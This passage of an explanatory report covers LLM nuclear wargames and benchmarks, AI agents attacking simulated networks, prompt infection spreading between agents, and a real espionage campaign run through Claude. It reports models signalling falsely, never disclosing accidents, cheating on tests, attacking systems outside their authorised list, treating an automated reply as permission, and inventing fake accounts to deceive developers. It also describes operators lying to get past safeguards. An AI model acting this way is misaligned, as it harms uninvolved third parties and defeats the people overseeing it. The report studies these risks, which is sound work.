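Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The program privately notified the affected model and prompted it to consider telling its rival, but no model ever disclosed an accident. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human habit of explaining other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances. The rivals' assumption wasn't unreasonable, though, because unexpected escalations often were deliberate. Accidents affected about 7% of all decisions, while the models went well beyond their public signals in 10% to 24% of theirs.

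### Deadlines, concessions and threats

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Against other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight with deadlines.

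GPT-5.2 won more often in games with deadlines because it escalated further. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900 in games with deadlines, which lies between threatening cities and giving a final warning. It passed 450 in only one of its six open-ended games, including self-play, but in all eight with deadlines. In one of these eight, it reasoned on the last turn that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover". Game theorists would expect some of this, because the other side can reward restraint only if it has time to do so, and there is no such time after a known last turn.

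The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because Payne used different scenarios for games with and without deadlines, and some of the deadline scenarios came close to encouraging nuclear use. In one, he told the players that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that they had to consider all options. He concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The samples are also small. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives roughly a 6% probability that a gap as large as Claude's would arise by chance, and the same for GPT-5.2. The two results aren't independent, because these models played some of the games against each other.

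Still, tests run before deployment can miss how a model behaves under a deadline. A tester who ran only open-ended crises would have judged GPT-5.2 the most restrained of the three models, and real crises often have deadlines.

In about 650 decisions, the models never made a concession, although eight of their 30 options were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. A losing side sometimes became less violent.

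Payne suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation, or that training makes escalation easier for them to learn than surrender. A simpler explanation is that his game gave players little reason to concede. The side on the higher rung of the escalation ladder gained territory, and several scenarios stated that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. The result still isn't reassuring, because real leaders hear similar warnings from their advisers. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban Missile Crisis by each agreeing to withdraw missiles, and a model that never proposes such a trade would be a poor adviser.

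Threats seldom worked. The opponent stepped down after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. For actions at 450 or higher, Payne gives the figure as 14% in one place and 18% in another. If real agents behaved like this, automated retaliation would deter less than its supporters hope. But Payne doesn't say how often a side stepped down when nobody had threatened it, so it isn't clear whether the threats made matters worse or had little effect.

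The games in which a model faced itself bear on the idea that near-copies might cooperate. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. The idea remains largely untested, because each pair played one game and the prompts Payne reprints don't tell a model that its rival is a copy.

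Payne also reports deliberate deception. On low rungs, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but on the middle rungs, Claude went further than it had signaled 70% of the time. Whether this could deceive the rival, and how much, depends on when the rival saw the signal, which his appendix describes inconsistently. In one passage signals are a way to communicate within a turn, but in another the rival sees them only after both sides have acted. If the second is right, a false signal could build or damage a reputation, but it couldn't mislead the rival about the move it accompanied.

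### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, took almost the opposite approach and asked a very large number of separate questions. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country must decide and adding sentences that raise the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, which produced 380,560 responses.

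In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers, compared with the 40% expected from picking at random. Almost all of the nuclear answers were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never made one.

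The models were much less consistent than these averages suggest. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Some of the differences were minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But on 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

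Such inconsistency would be hard for a user to notice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a particular question, an officer who asks once has an 80% chance of missing that recommendation, and a tester who asks five times still has a 33% chance. A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

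The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Some of these differences may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use, for example. When Jensen and colleagues read a sample of answers, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They therefore decline to call the differences bias. The pattern could still mislead a planner who asks a model to play the enemy, because if the model exaggerates North Korea's readiness to threaten, a pre-emptive attack might look more reasonable.

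The pattern also varies between studies. Elbaum and Panter summarise an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. That benchmark used older models and covered foreign policy more broadly.

Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference for the other five models.

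Restraint in a crisis also didn't carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Part of the reason may be that the models could only accept or refuse an agreement. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions.

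### Changing the language or the instructions

Touchent tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a board game about controlling a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and its rival Beta could not retaliate. A nuclear launch would destroy Beta and win the game at once. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians or morality. Alpha was losing badly in the "desperate" version, level in the "balanced" one and far ahead in the "dominant" one, where it would win without launching. Each model played each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

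The table gives the share of runs in which five of the models launched.

| Model | Desperate: English / Japanese | Balanced: English / Japanese | Dominant: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
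| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Models that sometimes held back in English launched far less often in Japanese. Japanese had little effect on GPT-5.2 and the four models not shown, which launched in most runs in every language.

In a follow-up test on Claude Sonnet, Touchent varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. When the prompt was in English and the model was told to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80%, which was not a significant change from 93%. The language of the reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the language of the prompt.

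Touchent proposes that Japanese carries stronger associations with the suffering that nuclear weapons cause. The model's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned civilian deaths or moral duty, although the prompt mentioned neither. But this explanation remains a guess. Hiroshima came up only once in 8,646 records of reasoning, and the word choices of the Claude model that translated the prompts may have contributed. The translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because both conditions used the same English prompt.

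Other languages could also make a model more dangerous. Gemini Pro launched in 53% of the dominant games in English, but in all of them in French and Portuguese. Claude Opus never launched in the balanced game in English, but did so in 30% of runs in Portuguese. An English-only safety test would have missed these differences, which matters because most armed forces don't work in English.

Elbaum and Panter tried to make a model less aggressive. They rebuilt Rivera and colleagues' wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, and only the neutral opening, and ran each version ten times. They chose Mistral-7B because its makers had done little to train it to avoid harmful answers, which should make it hard to restrain.

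The first change was to the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Lowering it from 1 to nearly 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. The second change was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Telling the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking its adversaries reduced it by 28%, and telling it to think about ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57%. With that last instruction there were no nuclear actions, compared with about six across the ten ordinary runs.

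Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They show that simple precautions can help, but their evidence hardly supports so broad a conclusion. They tested one small model, they did not measure whether the less aggressive agents still achieved their countries' goals, and the agents still escalated over the 14 days, though less steeply. A user who wants aggressive options can also leave out the precautionary instruction or write the reverse.

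Asking a model to think more carefully may not help by itself. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English, the model's launch rate in the dominant game rose from 40% to 93%. The instruction that worked in the Mistral experiment was to think specifically about how to reduce the danger.

### Why the game and the benchmark disagree

The two largest experiments seem to contradict each other. At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games, while the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark recommended nuclear use in under 2% of their answers. Differences between models can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 was in both experiments.

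Much of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from counting different things. The 95% is the share of games in which something happened at least once, and the 2% is the share of single decisions. A game lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one in about 28% of games of that length. Payne counts 28 actions at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn, which is about 4% of all decisions. Even if every model had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the share would be about 11%. The models in his game were still more aggressive, but by a much smaller margin than the difference between 95% and 2%.

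The remaining gap probably has several causes. The game had a winner, and a player gained ground by choosing a higher rung than its rival, whereas the benchmark asks for a recommendation and keeps no score. In Touchent's board game, launching guaranteed victory without penalty, and GPT-5.2 launched almost every time. In one run it cited the lack of a penalty as a reason. Across the three experiments, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use almost always, occasionally or very rarely, roughly in line with how much each set-up rewarded it.

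Repeated rivalry also matters, because in a game each side's aggression can provoke the other's, which is the spiral that theory predicts. A model can lose territory for ten turns, catch its opponent in a lie or run out of time, none of which can happen in a single question. The benchmark's scenarios may describe a crisis that is already tense, but the model's answer doesn't change what happens next.

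The lists of options also differ. Payne's ladder includes ten nuclear rungs, several of them well short of firing a weapon, so a model can take many small steps towards nuclear war. In the benchmark, the first nuclear step is an explicit threat, and all forms of restraint, from silence to an offer of talks, count as "no escalation". A model that would announce in Payne's game that it was considering nuclear weapons may choose a conventional threat in the benchmark.

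The benchmark is probably the closer guide to how a model would advise an armed force on a single question, while the game is closer to the situation of an agent that manages a crisis over many steps with orders to win. Neither gives a general rate at which language models start nuclear wars.

### Objections to wargames played by models

Some critics would say that the models are only playing a role. They were trained on a great deal of Cold War history and fiction, and may write what a reader would expect from a leader in a nuclear thriller. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever of the two states it played, and that three models given the same briefing behaved very differently, so the briefing didn't dictate their behaviour.

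Some of what looks like a model's personality probably comes from the role it was assigned. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but the profile of State Beta's leader already called him unpredictable and his style "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase in its reasoning, and Claude also wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played Beta.

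Role-play can be a weak excuse for a model's behaviour in a wargame, because a model in a real headquarters would also receive a role, a goal and a description of events as text. It might behave more cautiously if it recognised that the situation was real. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, and presented the decision as a board game partly for that reason. This suggests that models respond to how serious a request appears, so their behaviour in games is a poor forecast of what they would do when asked plainly. It also means that a user who describes a real operation as an exercise, perhaps innocently, may get the less cautious behaviour.

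Another objection is that nobody dies in a simulation, which is a good reason not to read the launch rates as a measure of a model's morals but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. In Touchent's English games, several models treated whatever the instructions left out as if it had no value. Real commanders also leave things they care about out of their orders, because they assume that any sensible officer would know them. An agent that treated those omissions the same way in a real conflict could cause harm that its user never wanted.

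The models also go out of date quickly. Touchent was testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 two weeks after the date on Payne's paper about Sonnet 4. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to whichever model an armed force installs next. But researchers have reported versions of the broader finding, that models sometimes escalate sharply and without an obvious pattern, for models from 2023 to 2026. There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which never launched in English unless it was losing. Jensen and colleagues add that a model's instructions, documents and tools may all change its behaviour, so an armed force would need to test the complete system it plans to use.

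The small number of games is the hardest objection to answer. Payne accepts that 21 games can't firmly establish all his findings. The benchmark makes the problem look worse, because the same model gave five identical answers to fewer than half of the escalation prompts. A second run of the same game could therefore easily go another way, particularly since one different move changes everything after it. Each pair of models met in only six games, spread across different scenarios, which left little room for repeats. Payne's most reliable results hold across all the games, such as the complete absence of concessions. The results about individual models, including the effect of deadlines, need many more games before anyone relies on them. Running the same scenario a few dozen times with a deadline and a few dozen times without one would settle the question of deadlines fairly cheaply. Having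 experienced officials play it too would show whether the models are any more dangerous than the people they advise.

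## Experiments: AI agents as attackers and in groups

In the wargames, a language model chose an attack from a list, and a program or another model worked out what happened next. Tests of hacking ability require an agent to carry out the attack itself on a simulated network. By December 2026, the best agents could take control of a well-protected simulated company without human help, although no security staff were there to stop them. In a different simulation, one of the same models attacked targets its testers had not given it.

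### How a cyber range works

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, build cyber ranges, which are networks of simulated computers and services. In most cases, they arrange the weaknesses in a range into a chain, so that each step gives the agent something it needs for the next. The agent starts with access to the network, as if someone had already broken in. The testers set a goal and a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They then leave the agent to work and count the steps it completes.

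AISI also uses smaller tests called "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

But each of these challenges tests only a narrow skill. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes them as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing how defenders monitor a network. A real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines, and an agent that is good at each separate skill can still lose track of the attack halfway through.

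### Results on three ranges

"The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" includes operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery. "Zero Energy", the newest and hardest, simulates a company doing valuable research, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The table shows how many attempts reached the final goal.

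| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
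| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Attempts that didn't finish The Last Ones often still completed many of its steps. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Both could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so some of its attempts may have failed only because they ran out of tokens.

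AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for the later version. The rise from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because Fisher's exact test gives a 37% probability of a gap at least that large between two equally capable models. GPT-5.5's score also changed between reports, from 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to AISI's later figure of 3. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview had improved, because the first version never finished it. The first version got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial machinery.

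AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It estimates how long each task in a set of narrow challenges would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

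The exact pace is uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. The newest models also complete nearly all of those six, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test network has separate sections for a company's offices, administrators and researchers. It encrypts or signs internal traffic, and software on its machines blocks suspicious programs automatically. The testers told the agents to gain administrative control of the research section and gave them no other guidance.

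Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With 95% confidence, its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, though not necessarily 100%. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

How the agents worked may matter more than their score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the agents formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An agent that can do its own research threatens more organisations than one that can only follow known methods, which is a threat mainly to those that have left a known weakness open.

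The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If a gang used GPT-6.2 Astra against real networks and only one attempt in twenty worked, each success would cost about $3,400 in model fees, which is little compared with a large ransom. The gang would still have to get into each network first and find a version of the model that would carry out the attack.

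### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection, but nobody investigates the alerts or removes the intruder. Suppose that each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance that defenders would notice and expel the agent. Even if it never made a technical mistake, it would complete all 32 only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance at each step, it would complete them 72% of the time. Nobody can estimate the true chance of detection from these tests, because the agents had no reason to avoid it.

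Zero Energy was also easier than its designers intended. A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no login credentials. A built-in Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The results therefore show a good deal about what an agent can do once inside a network, but very little about whether it can break in. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test both, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

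Some of the differences favour the defender in the simulation. Real companies have employees who make mistakes and systems that nobody has updated for years, and Zero Energy has neither. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. But he warns that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

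The security company Irregular got less dramatic results when it tested the same model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of difficulty except the highest, where neither solved anything. Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges. It did find previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software, which could be worth more to an attacker than control of a single company. Irregular's challenges and AISI's range have different targets and goals, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that Astra can defeat some strong defences but fails against many others.

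The testers on Zero Energy had also disabled the models' safeguards. Most criminals can't do that to a model they reach through a company's website, where the company can watch for misuse and block it. It is easier with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, although AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps.

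### Attacks on targets nobody chose

Someone who uses an agent as a weapon also needs it to attack only the intended target. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which an agent had to carry out a security test and was given a list of systems it was allowed to attack. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra went beyond that list and completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will later install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

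Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that no live system was at risk and that the testers had switched off the cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra attacked simulated internet targets less consistently but still completed some attacks.

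Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This looked like having a human in the loop, but no human was there to refuse. A person might have prevented some of the attacks by saying no, but probably not if they were a tired officer who gave the same answer as the automated reply. The experiment doesn't show how many attacks a refusal would have prevented.

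For an armed force, the most obvious danger is to people outside the conflict. Hospitals, neutral countries and the force's own allies may use the same software as the enemy, so an agent that tampers with it to reach the enemy can damage any of them. The victims would have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered the damage. In Payne's nuclear game, the models treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate, and a government whose hospitals had stopped working might well do the same.

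A user who runs many operations would have to expect an out-of-scope attack eventually. Ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one at Astra's rate in the simulation, and about a 48% chance at Sol's. Real operations would have different instructions and targets, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the risk grows with repeated runs.

The usual protections are also hard to use when an agent is meant to attack. OpenAI's classifiers should block this behaviour, but they do it by blocking hacking, which is what the user has ordered. AISI suggests monitoring and sandboxing, which means confining an agent to an isolated environment, but an agent sent against an enemy has to leave the sandbox. Its user could still let it connect only to the enemy's machines, but then it couldn't look anything up or fetch a tool when the plan fails.

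Some of the rise from none to 6.3% to 29.2% may have come from newer models being more skilled rather than less obedient, because AISI counted completed supply-chain attacks and left out failed attempts. But AISI also found that Astra carried out a wider range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so skill at completing attacks probably isn't the whole explanation.

The models may also have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, but thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Agents have also exceeded their permitted limits on real networks, as AISI's *Incident Report* and the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face show. Good results would be open to similar doubts, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its own alignment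 tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Smaller violations are common across companies. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often AISI found models taking shortcuts or breaking the rules in a hacking test, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are a poor guide to more serious behaviour. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, but only Sol completed out-of-scope supply-chain attacks. An armed force would have to test directly whether an agent will spare outsiders.

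### Malicious instructions that pass between agents

When agents work in a group, text that an attacker plants for one can reach the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Lee and Tiwari named this "prompt infection" in 2024. It is prompt injection with an added instruction to pass the text on, so each agent that obeys also infects the agents it deals with. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that doctored images spread through the agents' memories and conversations in the million-agent simulation that Hammond and colleagues cite, also from 2024.

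Newer experiments show how much the spread depends on the model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated worlds in which AI assistants share material with each other, some of it carrying a malicious instruction. The first step, infecting at least one assistant, succeeded in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

The researchers also ran three larger worlds for each model, each with 30 agents and up to 60 time steps. In each world, they gave infected material to three agents chosen at random. With GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection reached nearly every agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the infection started from the same places, but agents at the edge of the network stayed uninfected in every world. Choosing a more resistant model can therefore limit the damage considerably, even if it doesn't prevent the first infection.

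The infection spread steadily to about one new agent every two time steps, because agents could catch it only when they encountered infected material. At that rate, it would take 54 steps to reach the other 27 agents. If the number of infected agents had doubled every two steps, the infection would have reached everyone in about seven steps. The infection in the million-agent simulation followed this faster pattern. How often agents exchange material may determine whether a person has time to notice an infection and disconnect the group.

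Agents also changed the instruction as they passed it on. In the smaller worlds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of "goal infection", in which an agent adopts the attacker's goal, was 0.98. Its rate of full infection was only 0.71, because agents often kept the goal but reworded the part that told them to spread it. A filter that searches for the original wording can miss these altered instructions. The rewording may also slow the infection, since an agent that has lost the instruction to spread the goal can act on it without recruiting other agents. But in 65 of DeepSeek's 69 runs, the infection was still going when the simulation ended, so the measured chain lengths are too low.

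*Mind Viruses* (2026) tests something closer to persuasion. Agents kept a file that described their character and purpose, and an infected agent tried to talk others into rewriting theirs. In one conversation, the infected agent assured its target that nothing deceptive was going on. Targets often "cured" the infected agent by convincing it to rewrite its file again, which spread their own resistance.

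Infection rates fell substantially when the agents' instructions presented the conversation as social media, where messages come from strangers. This is a reason for armed forces not to tell their agents that messages from other agents on the same side are trustworthy. Infection rates also fell when the agents had coding tasks to do, mainly because the tasks distracted infected agents from passing the idea on. This protection seems fragile, since it depends on the agents being busy.

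A protection can end an outbreak without blocking every transmission. Epidemiologists use *R* for the average number of new cases that each case causes, and an outbreak tends to die out when *R* is below 1. If each infected agent would otherwise infect three others, blocking 70% of transmissions would reduce *R* to 3 × 0.3, or 0.9. In a large network, each initial infection would then lead to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, infected agents, including the first. Ten compromised agents could still do serious harm if they had access to weapons or secret files.

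Removing the source of an attack may come too late. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a case in which defenders found and corrected the agents that had started an attack, but the group still collapsed because those agents had already converted others. Infected agents are directly connected to malicious sources in the network, so a defender can use the map of connections to decide where to look. *Share-Borne AI Virus* finds that a few agents and pieces of shared material cause most of the spread. Isolating those few should work better than shutting down agents at random.

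This is harder when the network spans two organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an organisation can't see or control how another's compromised agent reaches its own agents. If two allied armies connected their planning agents, each could inspect its own and still receive a malicious instruction from the other's, possibly reworded.

Infection also strengthens instructions that a defender plants for an intruder's agents, because the agent that reads them could pass them to the agents that plan the next step. This would be risky for a company to try, because it couldn't be sure where the instructions would spread.

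All of these infections needed someone to plant the first instruction. The agents did the rest without further help.

### Group effects without an outside attacker

Falsehoods can spread through a network of models even when nobody has planted them. In Hammond and colleagues' experiment with news articles, each rewrite lost an average of about 6% of the remaining accuracy, which a person comparing only two consecutive versions could easily miss. The researchers asked for rewrites in different styles, which may do more damage than simple copying.

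Rewriting gradually destroyed factual detail in the news articles, but an attacker's goal often survived rewriting in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. A goal may be easier to preserve because it is short and every agent that adopts it restates it, whereas a date or a number is lost once one agent leaves it out. This is only a guess, because the experiments used different models and tasks. Harmful content can also fade as agents pass it along. The survey in *LLM agents security duality* calls this the "toxicity disappearing phenomenon" and notes that researchers have found ways for an attacker to counteract it.

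The evidence on collusion between language models depends more on human instructions. People set up the cooperation both when GPT-4 hid messages from its overseer and when two models wrote insecure code together, so neither experiment shows how often models would start colluding on their own. The German petrol stations' pricing programs apparently needed no such instruction, but they were not language models, and cooperating brought higher profits. Agents in a war might have a similar incentive if their commanders scored them on something that two opposing agents could both raise by holding back against each other.

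In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers, and posted comments from fake accounts that argued against accurate security reviews. The testers had not asked it to do either. A single agent ran the accounts, so this was not collusion, but a developer reading the discussion could have thought that several people independently disagreed with the reviewer.

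Influence operations already depend on that impression, and they have needed people to write the comments and keep each character consistent. An agent that invents such characters as a step towards some other goal could reduce that work, and could also start an influence campaign its user never planned. But the developers in AISI's test were part of the simulation. The test shows that Astra would try the tactic, not whether the fake accounts would have fooled real people.

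## Case reports: attacks in which people let AI agents act

Attackers on real networks may have to get past security staff and a model's safeguards, which the agents on AISI's hardest range didn't have to do, but some attackers have succeeded anyway. In the cases that companies published between August 2025 and November 2026, people went from directing an agent throughout a campaign to switching on a tool that could attack by itself. They still made some decisions, most importantly whom to attack, and many of the attacks that agents devised didn't work.

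### From directing to approving

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. It labelled the case GTG-2002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its term for people it catches misusing AI. A person directed the operation throughout, in a style of attack Anthropic calls "vibe hacking". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who sets a general goal, such as getting data out of a network. The agent then examines the network, writes and runs its own scripts, and keeps trying until it has finished, and the operator may never understand the system the agent is attacking.

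In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a much larger operation, which it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

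Each attack began when a person entered a target into the operators' software. The operators got Claude's help by lying about who they were. Their software split the work into small tasks for several agents, which searched the target's systems for weaknesses, often working on several targets at once. When the agents found a weakness, they worked out how to exploit it, wrote a report and waited for a person to approve the break-in.

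After approval, the agents entered the network, collected passwords and other credentials, and found out what each one gave access to. A person reviewed the credentials and decided whether the agents could use them to go further, particularly into sensitive systems. The agents then searched databases and sorted what they found by intelligence value, and a person approved the final selection. The agents kept written records throughout, so an operator could resume an attack days later. The group also appears to have given other teams its access to some networks.

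Some of the human approvals at critical steps came after the agents had already acted. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the agents tested their attack against the target before anyone approved it. In its example of a database theft, the agents created a hidden account and downloaded the results before a person decided what to keep, so the victim had probably lost the data by then.

### How much of the work was human

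Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. Its two examples allow a rough check. In the break-in, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the database theft, the agents worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

| Example | Shortest times | Longest times | Lowest possible human share | Highest possible human share |
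|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 2 of 62 minutes (3%) | 10 of 250 minutes (4%) | 2 of 242 minutes (1%) | 10 of 70 minutes (14%) |
| Database theft | 5 of 125 minutes (4%) | 20 of 380 minutes (5%) | 5 of 365 minutes (1%) | 20 of 140 minutes (14%) |

The human share of the time was therefore probably about 3% to 5%, well below 10% to 20%. Both estimates could be right, because people also chose the targets, built the software and started each attack. But Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. If an agent sends 10,000 routine requests and a person makes three decisions, the agent has carried out 99.97% of the actions, but the person may still have determined the outcome.

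The times also show how little checking an approval involved. A person who spends ten minutes on four hours of work can read a summary and perhaps test one password, but can't retrace how the agents reached their conclusions. This helped the attackers, because at ten minutes per review, one operator could approve break-ins at all 30 targets in five hours.

### What the critics doubted

Outside security experts questioned both the evidence and the claim of autonomy. Nobody outside Anthropic could check its account, because the company named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces (such as network addresses) that defenders can look for in their own records.

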